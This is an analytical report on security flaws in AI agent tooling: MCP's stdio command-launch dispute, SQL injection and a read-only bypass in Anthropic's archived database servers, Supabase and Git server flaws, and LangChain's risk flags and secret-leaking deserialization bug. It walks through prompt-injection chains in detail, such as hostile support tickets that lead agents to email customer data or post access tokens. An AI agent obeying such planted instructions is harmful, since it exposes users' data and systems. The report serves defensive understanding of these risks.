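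The summary doesn't clearly exclude OX's report either. It counts injection bugs as vulnerabilities when they arise from flaws in the specification or the official SDKs. The only stdio reports it expressly excludes are those limited to crashes and other denial of service, and running a stranger's command is far worse. The rejection must rest on the view that the SDK has no flaw because it is meant to launch the command.

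The project also keeps a complete list of intentional behaviors that it won't treat as vulnerabilities. The list is in a separate file in the specification's code repository. The summary page describes only one entry, attacks between stdio peers, and omits the advice to use stdio "with caution." Developers need the full list to know what the SDK leaves them to handle, but they have to follow a link from a page about reporting bugs to find it.

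Other documents that developers are more likely to read don't fill the gap:

- Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* for the Python SDK, as it stood in April 2026, explained how to report a vulnerability and had no warning about stdio.
- Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026), the transport's page in the current specification, has binding rules on line breaks and on what a server may print. It has none on who may choose the command. The revision of June 2025 had the same gap, although it gave the HTTP transport a security warning of its own.
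- Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* comes closest. It describes proxies, services that start servers on a client's behalf, and explains that an attacker who steals a proxy's access token can make it run any command. It recommends sandboxing, logging and extra authorization. However, its scenario begins with a break-in through the user's browser, whereas products like Bisheng simply offered the command box to anyone who registered.

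The best-practices guide also says stdio "is not inherently vulnerable" and recommends it for local servers because it allows only the client to access them. This may be what Anthropic meant by a secure default. A stdio server doesn't listen for network connections, so strangers can't call it directly. That protects a server that is already running, but doesn't restrict who chooses which command to run.

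The guide's consent rule for one-click installation works on a personal computer, where the user sees the exact command before approving it. It would not protect a shared server, because the attacker would be the one approving the command.

The policy's wording has changed since January, but the SDKs apparently have not. The website MCP Playground's *MCP STDIO RCE Vulnerability* reported that the problem was unpatched in the SDK as of July 2026. The current specification neither requires nor recommends that SDKs restrict commands, but an SDK's maintainers could add a restriction without waiting for the specification to change.

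### The argument for leaving the SDKs alone

One argument against changing the SDKs is that the function is meant to launch programs, because a stdio server is a program and connecting to it means launching it. FastMCP's maintainers gave OX this answer and cited the MCP specification. Common programming languages also have functions that launch programs, and when an application passes untrusted text to one, security researchers normally blame the application.

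The SDK also lacks the information to judge a command, because it receives the same two values whether the developer or a stranger typed them. Only the application can distinguish between these sources, and LangChain told OX that the application's author is responsible for checking untrusted input.

Finally, a strict filter would block legitimate servers, because developers write servers in many languages and start them in many ways. A looser filter would have to permit general-purpose programs such as Python, which run whatever code their arguments specify, so an attacker could put the harmful part in the arguments instead of the program's name.

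All of this is correct, and it means an SDK can't reliably separate good commands from bad ones. But an SDK could still make developers pause before they accept commands from users.

The argument also lets each project pass responsibility to another. FastMCP's maintainers pointed to the specification, LangChain pointed to the application's author, and that author may have assumed that an official SDK was safe. Some vendors had better reasons for rejecting OX's reports. Their products are meant to let users run code, or they run the code in a sandbox that keeps it away from other users' data. OX accepts that sandboxes protect this data, but notes that attackers could still use the vendor's machines to mine cryptocurrency.

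### The argument for a change upstream

OX bases its argument on what developers do. The CVEs leave little doubt that applications pass outsiders' text to the SDK. OX adds that the SDK gives developers "no red flags" while they write the code. The setting's name, `command`, is a hint, but nothing in the SDK warns developers that if they fill it from a form, anyone who uses the form can control the machine.

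OX then argues that "Developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them can't each be expected to discover the danger. This is the most persuasive part of its case, because Flowise's maintainers did discover the danger and tried to block it, yet OX still bypassed their protections.

The further claim that so many identical errors show the warning failed is harder to support. The first policy revision came in January 2026, after OX had found the problem in GPT Researcher, and several of the other CVEs date from 2025. Developers made those errors without a prominent warning, so the errors don't show how developers would respond to a good one in the SDK's own documentation. OX also didn't measure how many applications use the SDK safely, so the CVEs don't give an error rate.

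OX also exaggerates when it says that a change to the SDKs would "instantly" protect every dependent project. Each project would first have to install the new version. Projects that deliberately accept commands from users would then have to rewrite that feature or turn the protection off. But the SDK maintainers would do the design work only once, and new projects would get the protection from the start.

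### Would OX's remedies work?

OX's own findings count against its simplest proposal, an allowlist of programs that the SDK may launch. Flowise and Upsonic each had an allowlist that included Python and common package runners (tools that download and start software). Flowise also stripped out special characters. OX bypassed both lists by giving a permitted program arguments that made it run something else. OX presents this as a reason not to rely on filtering in individual products, but an SDK's list would fail in the same way if it checked only program names. Banning package runners would close that route but also break the many MCP servers that are started with them.

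The agent library llmist has an allowlist of this kind. It refuses commands that are not on the list unless the developer sets `trust: true`, and it rejects command strings that contain spaces or the characters used to chain commands. llmist's *MCP Security* describes the list as "a necessary mitigation, not a sufficient one", partly because it doesn't sandbox the program.

OX also suggested a stronger version, in which the developer lists the allowed commands and the user picks one. If each entry includes its arguments, the trick that defeated Flowise no longer works, because nothing the outsider types reaches the operating system. The shop's staff could choose "parcel tracking" from a menu, for example. But they couldn't add a server that the developer hadn't approved, which many of the affected settings pages were meant to let users do.

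Launching servers only from a manifest would have similar benefits and drawbacks. A manifest is a file that describes a server in advance, including how to start it, so the application only has to name the server. A manifest protects the machine only if outsiders can't write to it. Windsurf already kept its servers in a file, and the attack worked by getting the agent to add an entry.

OX also wants marketplaces to require manifests signed by verified developers. A signature would identify a server's publisher but wouldn't prove that the server is safe, and companies would still need a way to approve servers they write for themselves. Marketplaces do need better checks, since nine of the eleven that OX tried accepted its proof-of-concept malicious server.

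The remaining proposal is an opt-in flag, named `allow_unsafe_command_execution` in OX's sample code. According to flyingpenguin, OX wanted it to be mandatory for stdio settings with "dynamic arguments", meaning values that the developer hasn't fixed in advance. The SDK can't identify which arguments are dynamic, but it could require the flag for every launch, and OX's sample does set it for a fixed, harmless command. However, if every launch required the flag, every tutorial would include it, and developers would copy it without thinking.

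The flag would work better combined with the list of complete commands. The SDK would launch any command on the developer's list and require the flag for all others, so it wouldn't need to infer where a value came from. A careless developer could still copy a stranger's text into the list, but accepting free text would no longer be the easiest option.

This design might have protected DocsGPT, whose web page offered only remote servers, because developers have no reason to set the flag for a service that doesn't offer stdio. It would have done less for Flowise, whose maintainers knew about the risk and would probably have set the flag anyway. Windsurf would also have needed the flag, since a desktop editor has to launch whatever servers its user chooses. Flowise needed a sandbox around the programs it launched, and Windsurf needed to show the user the new command and wait for an answer.

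## Database servers published as examples, not for production

Alongside MCP, Anthropic published reference servers, short programs that show developers how to build an MCP server. Two of them let a model query a database. One was for SQLite, which keeps a whole database in a single file, and the other was for PostgreSQL (Postgres), which many companies use for live data. Researchers found SQL injection flaws in both. Anthropic archived both in May 2025 without releasing a repaired version of either, and developers still download the Postgres server in large numbers.

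### How the SQLite flaw helped a hostile ticket

Trend Micro's *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent* traces the SQLite flaw to code that put the caller's text directly into a database command. A parameterized query would have kept the text separate from the command.

Trend Micro's example is a support system much like the shop's. Suppose the system checks new tickets for prompt injection while they are marked "pending", and the agent reads only tickets marked "open". The attacker submits a ticket whose text ends the database command early and creates a second ticket, already marked "open", with instructions for the agent. The system never checks this second ticket. When a support engineer asks the agent to go through the open tickets, the agent follows the instructions and emails a file of customer data to the attacker.

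The shop's hostile ticket did not rely on SQL injection, so fixing the server would not stop every attack of this kind. The SQL injection flaw does, however, give attackers a way around the check.

Trend Micro's quick fix lets the calling program send values separately from the command. It also rejects any command that contains a semicolon, the character that separates SQL statements. Programs get the full benefit only after developers change them to send values separately. If a program still pastes ticket text into the command, the server will reject legitimate tickets that contain a semicolon.

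Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June 2025, thirteen days after Anthropic archived the code. Anthropic replied that the flaw was "out of scope" because the server was an archived demonstration. Trend Micro found no plan for a patch.

By then, people had forked the repository (made their own copy on GitHub) or otherwise copied it more than 5,000 times. Trend Micro concludes that the flaw is now inside thousands of agents, many of them probably in production, but the count doesn't establish that. GitHub counts forks of the whole repository, which held about twenty servers, and many people fork a project without ever running it.

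### Why the Postgres server was not read-only

Anthropic described the Postgres server as read-only, so a developer could reasonably expect that a hijacked agent might read the wrong data but could not delete any. The server used a read-only transaction to enforce this. A transaction is a group of database commands with a marked beginning and end, and Postgres blocks any change to data while a read-only one is open. The server opened the transaction, ran the model's query and then closed it with `ROLLBACK`.

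This worked for a single statement. If the model sent `DROP SCHEMA public CASCADE;`, which deletes all the tables, Postgres returned an error. But Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) shows that the server also accepted several statements in one request. An attacker could put `COMMIT;`, which ends a transaction, in front of the deletion:

| What Postgres receives | What happens |
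|---|---|
| `BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY` | Postgres starts refusing changes |
| `COMMIT;` | The transaction ends, and so does the protection |
| `DROP SCHEMA public CASCADE;` | Postgres deletes all the tables |
| `ROLLBACK` | Postgres warns that no transaction is open |

The middle two rows are the attacker's request. In Datadog's example, a chatbot user says the company is preparing for a migration and asks the agent to run the two statements exactly as written.

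The fix is to send the query as a prepared statement, which Postgres limits to a single statement. Datadog's patch also closes the database connection after every call. The server had been reusing connections, so an attacker could end the transaction, set a time limit of one millisecond, and make other people's later queries on that connection fail. Datadog advises developers to give the server a database account with few permissions in any case. That would prevent the deletion but not the change to the time limit.

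Even a repaired server would leave developers with risks to manage. Pauly, in *Why is Anthropic's archived Postgres MCP server still getting 312k installs*, points out that the model can read any password or key stored in the tables and pass it to the model's provider. A read-only transaction also allows some actions that don't change the tables. Yaw Labs' *@yawlabs/postgres-mcp* gives the example of ending another user's connection, which works if the database account has permission. Pauly and Yaw Labs both offer competing servers, but these limits follow from how Postgres works.

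### A repair that never reached the package

Most developers don't take the Postgres server from its repository. They install it as a package from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. Datadog's timeline, with the date of the last release from Ecosyste.ms (2024), shows what happened in each place:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Anthropic publishes the first version, which has the flaw |
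| 27 November 2024 | A researcher reports the flaw to Anthropic |
| 4 December 2024 | Anthropic publishes version 0.6.2, which still has the flaw |
| 1 April 2025 | Datadog, unaware of the first report, reports the flaw and supplies a patch |
| 9 April 2025 | Datadog sends the patch to Zed Industries, which has its own fork and releases a repaired version that day |
| 29 May 2025 | Anthropic repairs the code in the repository and archives the server |
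| 10 July 2025 | Anthropic deprecates the server |

Version 0.6.2 is still the last one on npm. In August 2026, Yaw Labs wrote that the flaw had never been patched there.

In August 2025, Datadog found that people were downloading the deprecated package about 21,000 times a week from npm and another 1,000 times from Docker Hub. npm downloads then rose. Pauly counted 100,059 in November 2025 and 312,391 in one month of spring 2026. Socket's *@modelcontextprotocol/server-postgres* showed 61,057 a week in April 2026, nearly three times Datadog's figure. Yaw Labs still gave about 20,000 a week in August, probably repeating Datadog's old number.

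Download counts do not show how many people use the server. Pauly attributes the downloads to demonstrations, automated builds, new projects and a growing number of teams that use the server on real data. MCP as a whole was also growing fast, so the notice may have deterred some people even as total downloads rose, though it clearly did not deter most.

### How the warning got lost

Trend Micro says that Anthropic clearly advertised the SQLite code as a reference implementation, not for production. As of April 2026, the Model Context Protocol maintainers used the code repository's README (its introductory page) to describe the servers there as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions".

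In December 2024, the main README already used the term "reference implementations" but had no warning about production, according to a copy preserved in Ecosyste.ms' *Model Context Protocol Servers*. It said the servers showed how to give models "secure, controlled access to tools and data sources", and it called only the community-written servers untested. A Model Context Protocol fork made after the archiving in May 2025 still opens without the production warning, so the maintainers must have added it to the main README later.

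A warning added to a repository also doesn't reach existing forks, which keep the README from when they were copied unless their owners update it. One Model Context Protocol fork that was still online in August 2026 had a README from early 2025, which listed the SQLite and Postgres servers as current and had no production warning.

The npm package has its own README. Socket's copy describes "read-only access to PostgreSQL databases" and doesn't mention the flaw or the archiving. npm marks the package as deprecated and normally displays such a notice during installation. But developers usually install an MCP server by adding a few lines to an AI application's settings, and the application then runs the installation command in the background, so they may never see the notice.

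In April 2026, the official README had a warning about production use at the top but still included sample settings that install the archived Postgres package. These few lines are the easiest part to copy, and a developer who gets them from a tutorial or chatbot receives a working server without the warning.

The strongest warning is in the archive's README, where the Model Context Protocol maintainers state that they provide no security guarantees and will not fix bugs. They refer readers to the maintained repository for production use, but that repository's README says its servers are not for production either. The maintained repository also has no Postgres server, as Pauly notes, so a developer who heeds both warnings has to look for an alternative.

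### What a vendor owes the users of an example

Example code has to be short to teach anything. Pauly counts about 130 lines in the whole Postgres server. Adding time limits, table permissions and logging would obscure the part that shows how MCP works, and no single set of protections would suit every database. Vendors would probably publish fewer examples if they had to maintain each one for years. Pauly sells an alternative, but still thinks Anthropic was right to treat the server as a demonstration.

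Publishing a server as an example is a good reason to leave protections out, but it doesn't excuse a protection that fails. A developer who installs a read-only server is relying on the specific claim that it can't change data. They can't learn from a general notice about production use that this claim is false, and someone experimenting on a database they care about would also want to know that.

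Anthropic only had to publish one more version, because the fix was a few lines long and already in the repository. The official sample settings don't name a version, so many people who copied them would have received the fix automatically. The Model Context Protocol documentation now advises developers to name an exact version and change it when a security fix comes out, but no version of the Postgres server with the fix has been published.

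The Model Context Protocol maintainers have narrowed what they accept responsibility for. In an early security policy, they invited researchers to report flaws in the reference servers. In a revision, they still accepted reports but offered no bounties. In a later version, they declared the repository "not eligible for security vulnerability reporting", which leaves researchers without a private way to report a flaw in these servers.

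### The Git server, which Anthropic did repair

Anthropic handled a third reference server differently. This server lets a model work with Git, which most programmers use to track changes to their code. *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, by the security startup Cyata, describes three flaws that an attacker could exploit through prompt injection, for example by planting instructions in a project's README.

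One flaw resembles the Postgres problem. A developer could start the server with an option that limited it to one repository, but the server never checked whether later requests stayed within that limit, according to OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025). A second flaw let an attacker pass extra options to Git and overwrite files. The third let the agent turn any folder on the machine into a Git repository. If the developer had also installed the Filesystem reference server, an attacker could combine the flaws to run commands.

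Cyata reported the flaws in June 2025. Anthropic accepted the reports in September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Bugs Found in Official Anthropic Git MCP Server*, and released fixes in December. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s official Git MCP server hit by chained flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the tool for creating repositories. Six months is slow, but the fixes reached the package that developers install. Each flaw also has a CVE, whereas Datadog and Trend Micro list none for the flaws in the database servers.

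Only the Git server got a repaired release, probably because it was still maintained. The maintainers had once listed it as archived, like the other two servers, but later resumed work on it. All three were reference implementations, so that label can't explain the difference.

Shahar Tal, Cyata's chief executive, called it "the one developers are expected to copy". That is a strong reason to fix examples even if nobody should run them in production, because developers who learn from an insecure example may repeat its mistakes in their own servers.

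### Two maintained servers with documented risks

HashiCorp and Supabase maintain MCP servers for their own products, and both describe the security risks in their documentation.

HashiCorp's server connects agents to Vault, a product that stores passwords and other secrets. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* lists prompt injection, hostile tool descriptions, tools that change after approval, and malicious servers that override a trusted server's tools as risks. It also tells developers to check a model's output before applying any changes.

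HashiCorp does better than the MCP specification by naming the risks, but its explanation of prompt injection is misleading. It attributes prompt injection to poor validation of user input and says the MCP server executes the injected instructions. In fact, the model follows them, and the server may then receive a valid request. A developer who relied on this explanation might validate every input and consider the problem solved. HashiCorp also excludes the "inherent vulnerabilities" of AI models from its threat model, and the tendency to follow injected instructions is arguably one of them.

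Supabase, which hosts Postgres databases, has much clearer documentation, partly because researchers at General Analysis publicly demonstrated an attack on its server. Willison (2025) summarizes the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer asks the coding agent Cursor to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions to read a private table of access tokens and add the contents to the ticket as a new message, where the attacker can read them. The Supabase server alone supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out.

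Supabase was already recommending read-only mode, which would have prevented the agent from posting the tokens. But it explained the setting as a way to stop the agent from "making unintended changes to your database". Developers who weren't worried about accidental changes had no reason to think it also protected them from theft. Willison urged Supabase to be much more explicit.

Supabase wrote in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that it knew of no customer who had lost data this way and that its row-level security, which limits the rows each user can see, had stayed in force. This was weak reassurance, because the agent in the demonstration used an account exempt from those limits. Supabase was more candid about its own defenses, writing under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong" that they had reduced the risk without eliminating it. It had been wrapping query results in text that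 told the model not to follow commands inside them, and had experimented with models that detect dangerous content.

Its main advice was never to connect an agent to production data. The author at first disputed the demonstration's setup, but came to accept that many people who build software with AI have only one database and develop directly on it. Supabase therefore knows that many of its users will find this advice hard to follow.

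Supabase now explains prompt injection in its setup guide with a support-ticket example, and links to the explanation before the installation steps. It tells developers to use a project without real data, to keep approving each tool call by hand, and not to give customers access to the server. For developers who must connect real data, it recommends turning on read-only mode and limiting the server to one project.

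Supabase's read-only mode is harder to bypass than that of Anthropic's Postgres server. It runs queries as a database user who has no permission to write, so ending a transaction early doesn't let an attacker change data. The agent can still read private data and could send it out through another tool.

Read-only mode and the project setting are both off unless the developer's configuration includes them. As of July 2026, Supabase's README labels both "Recommended by default", which a hurried reader could take to mean they are already on. The basic server address in that README includes neither, and without the project setting an agent can reach every project in the account. Supabase's dashboard fills in both settings, so a developer's protection depends on where they copied the address from. The setup guide's sample for automated builds sets the project but not read-only mode. One group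 of tools, for file storage, is off by default, but only to reduce the number of tools.

### How common such flaws are

Two surveys have looked for similar flaws across many MCP servers. In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser studied more than 19,000 open-source repositories for Trend Micro. An AI agent flagged 17,558 possible vulnerabilities, and a second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. Another agent checked a random sample of 2,287 and kept 438, of which the researchers confirmed 93 by hand. The most common types among the confirmed flaws were SQL injection (26%) and flaws that let an attacker run code (22.5%).

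About 4% of the sampled reports were therefore real. Oliveira and Fiser apply this percentage to the 19,000 repositories and estimate that around 770 (range 600 to 1,650) are vulnerable. This is a mistake, because 4% is a share of flagged flaws, not of repositories. Applied to the 15,000 flagged flaws, it gives roughly 610 real ones, some of which would be in the same repository. The true number could be higher, since the researchers didn't check what the agents missed or discarded. They also chose not to count missing authentication, which MCP makes optional.

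Akamai examined about 300 official MCP servers, using an AI-supported tool to review how each one handled logins, permissions and commands to the system behind it. It reported vulnerabilities in three database servers but gave no overall rate, so the survey can't show how many of the 300 are safe. It does show that the problem extends well beyond example code:

| Server | Flaw | Vendor's response |
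|---|---|---|
| Apache Doris | The server checked the query but not the database name, which it placed in front of the query | Released a patch about a month after Akamai's report |
| Apache Pinot | Anyone who could reach the server could query it without a login, and the server checked only that a query began with `SELECT` | Added an optional login within two weeks, but left the SQL injection flaw in the code |
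| Alibaba RDS | Anyone who could reach the server could retrieve descriptions of the database's tables | Declined to fix it |

The Doris and Pinot developers had tried to block dangerous queries, as Anthropic had with its read-only transaction. In all three cases, the protection covered only part of what the database would run, so an attacker could put harmful commands in the rest.

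## LangChain: from written warnings to changed defaults

The company LangChain maintains an open-source agent framework of the same name. Since 2023 it has told developers about risks through a policy page, a separate package for dangerous code, options with alarming names and, most recently, changed defaults. Developers downloaded the framework about 98 million times in one month of late 2025, according to statistics cited by Cyata (2025), so each of these decisions affected a lot of software.

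### The security policy

LangChain's current security policy advises developers to limit an agent's permissions to what the application needs, for example by using read-only credentials. It also advises them to assume that a model may do anything its permissions allow, such as deleting data if its database credentials permit it. Because no single protection is perfect, the policy recommends combining several.

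The second rule is especially useful because it applies whether the model makes a mistake, obeys a malicious user or follows injected text. But as of November 2026 the page never mentions prompt injection. It attributes the danger to models' errors, and each of its three examples begins with a user who asks the agent for something harmful, such as dropping a database table. A developer whose users are all trusted employees could conclude that the page hardly concerns them, even though the shop's support staff are trusted too and the attack on their agent arrives in a customer's ticket.

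The examples also deal with one tool at a time. Even if the shop's developer followed them closely and gave the lookup tool read-only access to a single table, the hostile ticket would still work, because the attack only requires the agent to read records and send an email. The general rule covers this case only if the developer applies it to all the tools together.

LangChain does use the term "prompt injection" elsewhere. When it announced its package for experimental code, LangChain (2023) explained that a model's output can be harmful by accident or "maliciously, through techniques like prompt injection". LangChain's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 9 February 2026, lists "Prompt injection without demonstrated exploitability" among the reports the company usually rejects. Security researchers are therefore more likely than agent developers to see the term in LangChain's policies.

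### What the bug bounty left out

LangChain's earlier *Updated security policy* excluded the experimental package and all tools from its bug bounty, which pays researchers for reporting vulnerabilities. The policy explained that tools interact with the real world and that developers "are responsible for the security of their tools". LangChain took much the same position in the dispute over MCP's stdio transport.

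Excluding tools makes sense because a tool for deleting files is supposed to delete files, and the company can't pay everyone who shows that it does.

The policy also said that code "documented with security notices" would probably not qualify, although the maintainers would decide case by case. This is harder to defend because it gave researchers less reason to check whether developers could safely use code that carried a warning. It also let the maintainers write a warning when fixing the code would have taken more work.

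The 2026 policy's list of exclusions doesn't mention security notices. It still excludes the experimental package and problems that affect LangChain's users but involve no vulnerability that LangChain controls. The shop's agent would fall into the second group because its developer chose the combination of tools.

### A separate package for dangerous code

The experimental package dates from July 2023. Harrison Chase, LangChain's chief executive, moved three components with published vulnerabilities out of the main package in *remove CVEs* (Chase, 2023). PALChain has a model write Python code and then runs it, SQLDatabaseChain does the same with database queries, and the third component loaded prompts from Python files. Chase said the move involved "Zero changes to functionality" and gave developers a week to migrate.

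The company announced the package under the title "Goodbye CVEs, Hello `langchain_experimental`", which described the main package reasonably well. Most developers did not need these components, and the move removed the code from their programs without requiring them to read anything.

For developers who did need the components, little changed except the label. LangChain's introduction to the package recommends that they use a sandbox and talk to their security team. It adds that code without a security notice may still need precautions, so developers can't rely on the notices to find the dangerous parts. The name isn't much help either, because "experimental" usually suggests that code may change or break, not that a stranger may be able to run commands through it.

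The CVEs continued in the new package. The maintainers had tried to make PALChain safer by prohibiting certain terms in the Python code the model writes. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-375* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, names eight attributes they had failed to prohibit, any of which could let an attacker run code of their choice. The entry rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10.

### Options named as dangerous

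In 2024, LangChain started requiring developers to set a flag before using some risky functions. React had done the same years earlier with `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, which inserts raw HTML into a page. React's *Dangerously Set innerHTML* explains that the name "is intentionally chosen to be frightening".

LangChain requires developers to set the `allow_dangerous_requests` flag for tools that let a model send web requests. The danger is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker gets a server to contact a machine that outsiders can't reach. If the shop's agent had such a tool, an attacker could submit a ticket telling it to open an internal administration page. Without the flag, the program stops with an error as soon as it creates the tool. The message in LangChain's source code gives a request to an internal server as an example and recommends sending requests through a proxy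 (an intermediary that can block some addresses).

Yurtsev (2024) introduced the flag on 7 March 2024 in *Add dangerous parameter to requests tool*. The documentation already called the tools dangerous, and Yurtsev wrote that it was "Not clear whether adding an opt-in parameter is necessary or not". But an error reaches developers who never open the documentation. Yurtsev also added a second flag, for developers who load tools by name, and gave a reason in its error message that applies to both flags, which is that some tools carry a risk that "is not intuitively obvious". Developers may not realize, for example, that a web tool can also reach everything behind the company's firewall.

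The other main flag, `allow_dangerous_deserialization`, controls whether pickle files can be loaded. Pickle is Python's format for storing program objects, and LangChain uses it for some saved models and search indexes. LangChain's *allow_dangerous_deserialization* warns that a pickle file altered by an attacker can run any code on the machine that loads it. LangChain's *Allow passing `allow_dangerous_deserialization` when loading LLM chain* says the flag was meant to keep pickle files from being loaded "without user's notice".

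Both flags caused problems inside LangChain. Some of its larger components create the guarded objects for developers but didn't pass the flag along, so developers who were willing to accept the risk had no way to opt in. Lee fixed one such component in *add allow_dangerous_requests for OpenAPI toolkits*, and the maintainers made a similar fix for models hosted by Databricks.

The message can also reach someone who can't do much about it. In the forum post *When using RAG in Prompt Studio, an error occurs*, a customer of the data company Dataiku asks for help with the pickle error, which appeared while they were testing a model in Dataiku's product. The instruction in the message was to set a Python option, but someone else had written the product's Python code.

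A flag also protects only the functions that check it. After LangChain introduced the pickle flag, a researcher found another function that loaded pickle data for the same kind of search index. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1514* (2026) describes how an attacker could use that function to run commands.

Once a developer sets either flag, the function works as it did before. LangChain describes the purpose of *allow_dangerous_requests* as forcing users "to acknowledge the risks". The flag doesn't set up the recommended proxy or check whether the developer has one.

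React requires slightly more of the developer, who has to wrap the text in an object meant to show that the program has already cleaned it. If the developer passes a plain string by mistake, React doesn't display it. The wrapper doesn't prove that the text is clean, but it applies to only one piece of data, while LangChain's flag covers every request the tool will ever make, including any suggested by a ticket.

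### Do developers think before setting a flag?

There seems to be no count of how often developers set LangChain's flags without reviewing the risk, but the flags are easy to copy. A translated copy of LangChain's own tutorial sets `allow_dangerous_requests` to `True` on the tools it creates. The tutorial has to do this because the tools don't work without the flag, but a developer who starts from it may never see the error message.

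The best available evidence concerns a similar option, `trust_remote_code`. Some AI models need their own Python code to load, and this option allows that code to run on the developer's machine. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found about 45,000 model repositories with such code on five platforms. They then read and classified 612 discussions and code changes about this option or its equivalent in PyTorch, a library for building AI models.

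Many developers assumed the option only let the program load metadata (descriptive information about the model). Others confused it with choosing a particular version of the model. A third group understood the danger and worked around it, for example by downloading the files and editing them by hand.

This shows that some developers set the option without knowing what it does, but not how common that is, because someone who copies the line and finds that it works has no reason to post about it. The option's name is also milder than LangChain's. Readers can't tell from "trust" what could go wrong, and "remote code" doesn't make it clear that the code will run on their own machine.

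Siddiq and colleagues also compared what the platforms do about this code, as of October 2025. None had comprehensive sandboxing for it.

| Platform | Warnings to developers | Checks on uploaded code |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Warnings on the website, but none beside the sample code on model pages | Automated scans, mostly for known malicious patterns |
| ModelScope | A warning after the download | None documented |
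| PyTorch Hub | Warnings in the documentation and a prompt that asks whether to trust the source | None documented |
| OpenMMLab | None documented | Maintainers review every contribution |

OpenMMLab does not need warnings because its maintainers do the checking that the other platforms leave largely to developers. However, it had 16 repositories, compared with about 2.1 million on Hugging Face.

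### How user data passed for LangChain's own objects

In December 2025, Cyata reported a flaw that no flag or warning had covered. It became CVE-2025-68664, with a severity of 9.3.

LangChain often converts its objects, such as messages, into text so that it can save or transmit them. Later it rebuilds the objects from the text, which is a form of deserialization. To recognize its own objects, it marks each with the key `lc`. One kind of marked entry is a placeholder for a secret:

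`{"lc": 1, "type": "secret", "id": ["OPENAI_API_KEY"]}`

When LangChain rebuilt this entry, it substituted the value of the environment variable `OPENAI_API_KEY`. Environment variables are settings that the operating system passes to a program, and developers commonly keep passwords and access keys in them.

LangChain should have altered any ordinary data that contained an `lc` key, so that it couldn't later mistake the data for one of its own objects. It didn't. An attack on the shop could therefore work like this:

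1. A ticket contains instructions that get the model to include the entry above in its response.
2. The entry ends up in one of the extra fields that LangChain stores with each response.
3. LangChain converts the response to text, for example while streaming it to the user's screen, and leaves the entry unchanged.
4. LangChain rebuilds the response, takes the entry for its own placeholder and fills in the real key.

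The attacker still has to get the key out. If the rebuilt data goes back into the conversation, the agent may reveal the key. Cyata also found a route for an attacker who can't see the agent's replies. A marked entry could make LangChain create an object for connecting to Amazon's AI service, and that object sends a web request as soon as it is created. The attacker could choose where the request goes and have LangChain include an environment variable in it.

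The advisory, reproduced in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), lists a dozen ways an application can be vulnerable, including through ordinary features for logging and storing conversation history. A developer could be exposed without calling the function that rebuilds objects. Better documentation would have done little to protect them, because they had only trusted LangChain to read back its own output.

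LangChain acknowledged the report within a day and published the advisory on 24 December, less than three weeks later. It paid Cyata a $4,000 bounty. According to Cyata, the project had never paid a bounty of more than $125 before.

### The repair and what it broke

LangChain now wraps ordinary data that contains an `lc` key in a second marker, and treats anything inside that marker as plain data. This was enough to fix the bug that Cyata had reported. The maintainers also changed three defaults of `load()`, the function that rebuilds objects, in response to findings from two other researchers:

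| Old default | New default | Programs that could break | How to restore the old behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild any class on a broad list, including other companies' models | Rebuild only classes from LangChain's core package | Those that load other classes | Name the classes in `allowed_objects` |
| Fill in secrets from environment variables | Leave environment variables alone | Those that save a model's settings and rely on the environment for its key | Set `secrets_from_env=True` |
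| Load prompt templates in the Jinja2 format | Refuse them | Those that load such templates | Set `init_validator=None` |

Jinja2 templates are text with gaps for the program to fill, and they can also contain instructions that run Python code. Cyata found no way to run code just by loading a template, but the code would run if the program later filled in the template.

These changes broke working programs because they relied on the same conveniences as the attacker. A developer might save a chat model's settings with a placeholder for its key and expect LangChain to fill in the key on loading. `load()` can't distinguish that placeholder from an attacker's. In the JavaScript version of LangChain, which had a similar flaw, a missing secret now causes an error. Docker's *CVE-2025-68665* says this is better than "silently continuing with null", meaning without a key.

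The maintainers had good reason to accept the breakage, because the stricter defaults limit what an attacker can do by sending text straight to `load()`. The new marker doesn't help in that case, since it only protects data that passes through LangChain's own conversion to text. The maintainers also expected little disruption. Their migration guide begins with "No changes needed for most users", and other users can restore what they need with one argument.

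The guide may overstate how much will still load. It lists saved models from OpenAI and Anthropic among the objects that will, but the advisory defines the new default as covering only LangChain's core package.

LangChain released the changes in versions 1.2.5 and 0.3.81. A change in the last number conventionally means a small fix that is safe to install, so some developers were probably surprised when their programs stopped working. But the numbering also led many to receive the safer defaults in a routine update. PyTorch made a similar tradeoff when it changed how it loads files.

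### Whether the new default is safe

*LangChain load() is basically eval()* (2026), a critique by the security training company SecDim, argues that the repair left the main problem in place. `eval()` is a function that runs whatever text it receives as code. The critique concerns the JavaScript version, but its argument applies to both versions because `load()` still builds objects and looks up secrets according to instructions in its input. SecDim proposes splitting `load()` into three functions. The first would read the text, the second would check it against the developer's rules, and the third would create objects only after that check.

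SecDim recognizes that it may be too late for such a large redesign, and asks at least for a stronger warning and a new name, `dangerousLoad()`. This is hard to reconcile with its own observation that developers often ignore warnings. It says that React's use of an alarming name has a record of success, but gives no figures. Renaming the function would also break every program that calls it, including those that only load their own trusted files, whereas the changed defaults affected only some of these programs.

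LangChain has since strengthened the warning. The reference manual's entry for *load* tells developers not to use the function with untrusted input and to treat saved objects as "executable configuration rather than plain text". The entry explains that a saved model can include the web address it sends requests to, so an attacker who supplies the file can direct those requests to their own server. LangChain considers this expected behavior because the function is meant to restore the settings it finds.

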